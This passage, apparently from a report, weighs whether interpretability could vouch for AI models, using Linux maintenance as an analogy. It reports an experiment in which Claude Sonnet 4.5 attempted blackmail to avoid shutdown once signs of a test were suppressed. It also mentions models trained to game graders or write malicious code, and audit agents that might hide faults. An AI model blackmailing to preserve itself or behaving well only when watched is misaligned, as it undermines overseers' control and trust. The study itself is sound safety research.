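Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of features would do more than explain particular behaviours. Somebody who had one could make statements about everything in the model, and might catch dangers that nobody had thought to test for. *Enumerative safety* is the hope of vouching for a model by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous. It would need at least:

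- a complete list, since the one missing feature could be the dangerous one
- a correct description of every feature, including what it responds to in rare situations
- knowledge of how the features act together
- an agreed way of telling which features are dangerous.

It is hard to tell which features are dangerous. Elhage and colleagues expected any model that has learned about the world to have features for unpleasant things such as deception. A model needs them to summarise a crime novel, so finding one is little evidence that the model is dangerous. They thought researchers might instead be able to show that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. That would require knowing how the features connect, which a list of features doesn't show. The Linux kernel's fault with pinned memory was also in how its parts connected.

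The lists are also very long. Longterm Wiki reports that more than 30 million features were extracted from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and gives an estimate, which it credits to Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that even small models may have a billion or more. Someone who read one description a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to read 30 million. If the 3,021 developers who contributed to Linux 7.3 shared the work, they could read 30 million in about a month and a billion in just under three years.

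So a large group could read the list of features. Checking how they act together would be much harder, because 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs, compared with 2.6 million pairs for the entries in MAINTAINERS.

### The argument from Linux

The way Linux works suggests a reason for optimism about AI models:

1. Nobody understands all of Linux, yet people who each understand a part of it keep it working.
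2. People can divide a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) among themselves in the same way.
3. So nobody needs to hold the whole model in mind for people to understand it well enough to vouch for it.

The interpretability researchers Sharkey and colleagues compare reverse engineering software with reverse engineering a network. Elhage and colleagues wrote that being able to break a network into features allows people to reason about it "without fitting the whole thing in our heads". The argument from Linux's maintainers is this report's own extension of the comparison, from how a program works to how people share the knowledge of it. The parallels below between features and files, and between descriptions of features and entries in MAINTAINERS, are part of the same extension.

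### Keeping a system working and vouching for it

Linux developers keep the kernel working, but vouching for it would be much harder. They publish releases with known regressions and repair faults as people report them. The simple faults that Palix and colleagues tracked survived for two and a half to three years on average. In 2017, the developers would have been wrong to vouch that Linux would not corrupt files.

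The first step of the argument therefore does not fully support its conclusion, even if people could divide a model as neatly as a kernel. The Linux record supports a more modest conclusion, that people who each understand part of a model might together notice and repair its faults. That is probably good enough for a chatbot that gets dates wrong, but not for a model that could cause irreversible harm.

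Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that risks often arise in unusual cases, which simplified explanations leave out. The Linux kernel's maintainers have the same problem with rare hardware, but someone who owns the hardware can usually report the fault and wait for a fix.

Linux's developers also get much of their confidence from tests and years of ordinary use. An experiment at Anthropic suggests that good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence for a model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool called the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. For each *token* (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary, the J-lens finds the direction in the activations that, on average over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token,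 now or later. Researchers can use these directions to read an activation as a ranked list of words, even when the model writes none of them.

In a made-up scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an assistant with access to a company's e-mail. The e-mails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lists included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs.

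Gurnee and colleagues then removed 28 directions for tokens such as "fake", "simulation" and "testing" from the model's activations and ran the scenario another 180 times. This time the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7 per cent. The share of runs in which the model's written reasoning described the scenario as a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. In most of the altered runs it still refused and gave ethical reasons, so the signs of a test were only one cause of its good behaviour. Removing the directions may have had other effects on the model.

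If a model's behaviour depends partly on whether the situation looks like a test, passing many tests is less reassuring than it would be for kernel code such as fan.c, which runs the same way on a tester's laptop as on a customer's. There is then more reason to look inside the model.

### Whether a network has parts to share out

People divided Linux into folders, functions and subsystems, named them and wrote down who looks after them. These boundaries are imperfect, as the overlapping entries in MAINTAINERS show, but they give newcomers somewhere to start. Most of the code was also written for a purpose. The developers Robillard interviewed often didn't know the reason for a piece of code, but they could reasonably assume that someone had once had one. No developer chose the individual weights in an AI model, so there is no one to ask why a weight has the value it does.

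The obvious parts of a network are its neurons, its layers and its *attention heads*, which move information from one position in the text to another. Sharkey and colleagues report that networks don't divide naturally into these parts, which matters for sharing out the work of explaining them. Suppose Ann looked after the first neuron in the network with French text, recipes and dogs, and Bob looked after the second. Neither would have a neuron that stood for just one feature, because all three features would show up in Ann's neuron and two of them in Bob's as well.

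Giving each person some features would make more sense, but the list of features depends on how researchers draw it up. When a text is a French recipe, the French arrow and the recipe arrow add up to a third arrow. One list could describe this activity with two entries, "French" and "recipe", and another with a single entry for French recipes. Both would rebuild the activations exactly, but a method set to use as few entries as possible would produce the second.

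Gurnee and colleagues met the same problem with the J-lens. The vocabulary contains more tokens than the activations have dimensions, so many different mixtures of token directions can describe the same activation. Ranking the tokens separately gives one set of active words, and looking for the smallest mixture that fits gives a different and usually less repetitive set. Gurnee and colleagues call the limit on the size of the mixture "somewhat arbitrary", and they varied it during the study. Researchers who study Linux agree on what the files are, though they disagree about who owns a file depending on whether they count commits or lines.

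A shared central part makes the division even harder. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for activity that a small mixture of token directions can describe. Later parts of the model amplify it much more than other activity, in some layers by about ten times as much as random directions, and a set of attention heads specialises in copying it between positions in the text. Many parts of the model therefore seem to depend on the J-space, as much of the kernel depends on memory management. The researchers found no evidence that the rest of the processing consists of clearly separate modules with their own jobs.

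Changes to a model are also harder to follow. Ana's patch changed a few lines in one driver, and everybody could see which ones. Further training can change any number of weights at once, so a list of features that researchers made earlier may no longer be right. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after the stage of training that turns it into an assistant. After that stage, the J-space contained reactions such as empathy and concern about safety while the model was still processing the user's message.

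The case for dividing a network among researchers anyway rests on two observations by Chris Olah, a pioneer of this research and a co-author of Elhage's paper. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said that the pieces researchers work on are small enough to understand objectively, and that the same features and circuits form in different networks, even when their training data and designs differ. If that holds for frontier models, knowledge of one model would partly carry over to the next. Somebody could then specialise in a kind of circuit, as Helgaas specialises in PCI, without having to start again after each training run.

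A system can be divided usefully even if nobody designed it. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, writing on Neuronpedia, compare AI models to living organisms, whose mechanisms also emerged without anyone intending them. Nobody designed the human body, yet it has organs, and doctors specialise in them. But anatomists took centuries to establish those divisions, and they had the advantage that the heart is in the same place in nearly every body.

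So the second step of the argument has some support but is unproven. People can find parts in a network that make sense to them, and these parts sometimes recur. Nobody has shown that the parts cover the whole network, or that different researchers would find the same ones.

### How much the present methods explain

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps behind individual answers of an 18-layer language model. They trained a substitute for the model's *multi-layer perceptrons*, the components that do much of the calculation at each position in the text. The substitute uses features that are easier to interpret, and the model with the substitute in place is called a *replacement model*. For a given prompt, the researchers can then draw an *attribution graph*, which shows which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

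The method has produced some discoveries. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a model that appeared to calculate the cosine of a large number. The graph suggested that the model was guessing by working backwards from an answer the user had proposed.

But the replacement model is a rough copy. According to the summary of *Circuit Tracing* in Knowledge Atlas, the largest version agrees with the original about the most likely next token on 50 per cent of prompts. If each token in a longer answer were an independent coin toss like this, the copy would match ten tokens in a row about once in a thousand attempts. (They aren't independent, and some text is much easier to predict, so the true rate is probably higher.)

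To explain a particular answer, the researchers therefore use a *local* replacement model, which adds back whatever the substitute got wrong, as Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains. Suppose a component's true output is 10 and the substitute's features account for 7. The missing 3 goes into the graph as an *error node*, which makes the total exactly right but doesn't show where the 3 came from. The graph also treats the attention patterns, which determine where in the text the model gets its information, as fixed, so it can show what the model did with a word but not why the model attended to that word.

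The study by Gurnee and colleagues measures something else, the share of the model's activity that lies in the J-space.

| Measurement | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which the replacement model has the same most likely next token | Knowledge Atlas | 50% |
| Variation in activations that lies in the J-space | Gurnee and colleagues | Never above 10% |
| Variation in the representation of a concept that lies in the J-space | Gurnee and colleagues | Median of 6–7% |
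| Trials in which changing the J-space part of a concept changed the model's answer as intended | Gurnee and colleagues | 59% |
| Trials in which changing the rest did so | Gurnee and colleagues | 5% |

The last two rows come from an experiment in which the model had to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, the researchers replaced its choice with another, such as soccer with rugby. They counted a trial as successful if the new item was among the five most likely answers. The J-space part of a concept made up only about a fifteenth of its representation but influenced the answer far more than the rest did.

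The J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, but this doesn't mean the J-lens explains less than 10 per cent of its behaviour. Variation in activity is not the same as importance, just as lines of code are a poor guide to what matters in the kernel. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and classified text about as well as before, but it did much worse at translation and at questions that take several steps of reasoning. Much of the other 90 per cent seems to deal with grammar and similar matters, but the researchers don't claim to have explained it all, and the figures don't show that it is harmless.

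They also describe gaps within the part they can read. The word lists are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the model's layers, and sometimes in later layers. The J-lens has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to name, so "prompt injection" (instructions smuggled into a model's input) appears as two separate words. A list of active words also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. For example, a list containing "nurse", "patient" and "deceive" doesn't show who is deceiving whom.

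The 50 per cent and the 10 per cent measure different things in different models, so nobody can combine them into a single figure for how much of a model researchers understand. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field was still far from reaching most of its goals.

### Labels written by machines

When there are millions of features, researchers leave much of the labeling to a language model, which reads passages where a feature was most active and writes a short description. To score that label, they can show it to a second model, without the passages, and ask that model to predict where else the feature will be active.

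Suppose the label is "French text" and the researchers try it on 1,000 new passages. The feature is active in 100 of them. The second model predicts that it is active in 120 and is correct for 80 of those, so the label has a precision of 67 per cent and a recall of 80 per cent.

The score depends on which passages the researchers choose. Elhage and colleagues note that many neurons in language models look easy to interpret when they are most active, but also respond more weakly to unrelated things. A label based on the strongest examples can miss these weaker responses. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of BERT, an older language model, in which the sentences that most activated a neuron seemed to have something in common. When the researchers tried another collection of text, the neuron responded most to different kinds of sentence.

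A high score is also less reassuring for safety than for general research. Suppose the feature is active in 10,000 passages, of which 9,990 are French and ten are requests for help with a burglary. The label "French text" would fit 99.9 per cent of them and be excellent by most standards, but anyone looking for dangerous features would skip a feature with that label. A random sample of 100 active passages would include at least one of the ten requests only about 10 per cent of the time.

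A label that predicts when a feature is active may give no information about what the feature does. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe, a simple detector trained to find one concept in the activations, may pick up information that the model encodes but never uses. Some newer methods describe activations in free text, which can express more than a list of words, but the researchers warn that these descriptions are more likely to be made up. It is safer to change the feature and see what happens, as they did with soccer and rugby. This is convenient with networks because researchers can repeat a run exactly with one thing changed.

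Even a catalogue of correct labels would not amount to understanding if nobody had read it, just as the mailing list archive did not in the case of Joon and Mei's noisy fan. The catalogue would also be less useful than the MAINTAINERS file for finding someone to ask, because a label points only to more examples of text.

Such a catalogue can still be very useful after something has gone wrong. If a model lies to a customer, researchers can search for features about deception, see which were active and read a few dozen labels instead of 30 million. To vouch for the model, though, they would have to find dangers that nobody knew to look for.

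### AI agents as the maintainers

Perhaps AI systems could do the reading. If each AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with some independence) covered 10,000 features, 3,000 agents could cover 30 million, and each could keep a record of what it had learned. Unlike human maintainers, they wouldn't take time off or change jobs. Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Claude when he translated Bun, so thousands is not an absurd number. Gurnee and colleagues have also tried using the J-lens in an automated system in which AI agents audit a model.

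This would help with the amount of work, but the agents would still need to combine the parts. An agent that knew 10,000 features would have to find out which of the other 2,999 agents knew something relevant, much as Joon had to find Mei. Checking every pair of features would be impractical even for agents, since it would take about fourteen years at a million pairs a second. They would need some way to pick out the pairs that matter, which Linux's developers don't have either.

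Suppose the agents nevertheless reported that the model was safe. On Hardwig's account, people could know this on trust if the agents had the evidence and people had good reason to rely on them. An agent would have to build a record of reliable work, as Helgaas has with Torvalds, by answering questions whose answers people can check.

Some suitable tests already exist. Gurnee and colleagues examined two models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, using ordinary prompts on which the models' answers looked normal. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that had learned to appeal to the biases of automatic graders, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code. Researchers could give agents a mixture of altered and unaltered models and count how many they sorted correctly. This would give an error rate, which nobody has for Torvalds's trust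 in his maintainers, but it would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers had thought to plant.

Agents that run on the model under examination, or on one trained in a similar way, might also share the faults they are supposed to find and so overlook them. They might also do excellent work on every feature except the few that matter, just as Jia Tan sent XZ Utils useful patches before adding the backdoor. People would still need a way to check the agents without relying on other agents, and for that they would need to understand part of the model themselves.

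### How much to aim for

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei described Olah's programme as an attempt to open the black box and understand all its pieces. Hendrycks and Hiscott think this is the wrong aim. They argue that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. They doubt anyone could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and suggest that if this were possible, the model would not have needed to be so large.

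That objection applies to one person trying to understand a model, but not to a group dividing the work. Nobody could explain Linux in a paragraph either, and its maintainers don't need to. The objection about rare cases is more serious for a group, because sharing the work among more people doesn't fill a gap in everyone's knowledge.

Their evidence is about a decade of disappointing results. A 2020 paper tested *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. The maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values, so they can't have depended much on what the model had learned. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one kind of task. When they changed its format slightly, those components explained less of the result.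 Sparse autoencoders also did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns "roughly nonexistent" in May 2025, fourteen months before the J-lens paper, and it would be hard to say the same of the blackmail experiment. They recommend *representation engineering*, which finds and changes patterns of activity across many neurons that stand for traits such as honesty. Hendrycks has a stake in the method, since the article describes his own group's use of it. But it would avoid the need to assign millions of features to anybody.

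Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once shared the ambitious aim, but in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) he and his team announced that they had moved away from it. They now pick problems that suit their skills and bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and they measure progress on test tasks that stand in for the real goal. They also recommend "method minimalism", which means first trying simple methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if these fail. In a talk the same month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where adjusting activations had worked better than more complex methods.

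Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision probably dead. A forum post, *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, quotes Nanda as saying he sees no "realistic world" in which researchers understand enough to give robust guarantees. But he thinks partial understanding has already been useful for safety. 80,000 Hours quotes him as a "big convert" to probes, which he calls boring but effective, and says he wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence.

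Linux's developers work in much the same way, combining several kinds of check that don't require anyone to understand the whole kernel. Gurnee and colleagues also don't think the J-lens is enough on its own. It takes little enough compute to run on large numbers of conversations and flag some for people to read. But a model might have practised a harmful behaviour so thoroughly in training that the behaviour no longer passes through the J-space, and then the list of words would show nothing unusual.
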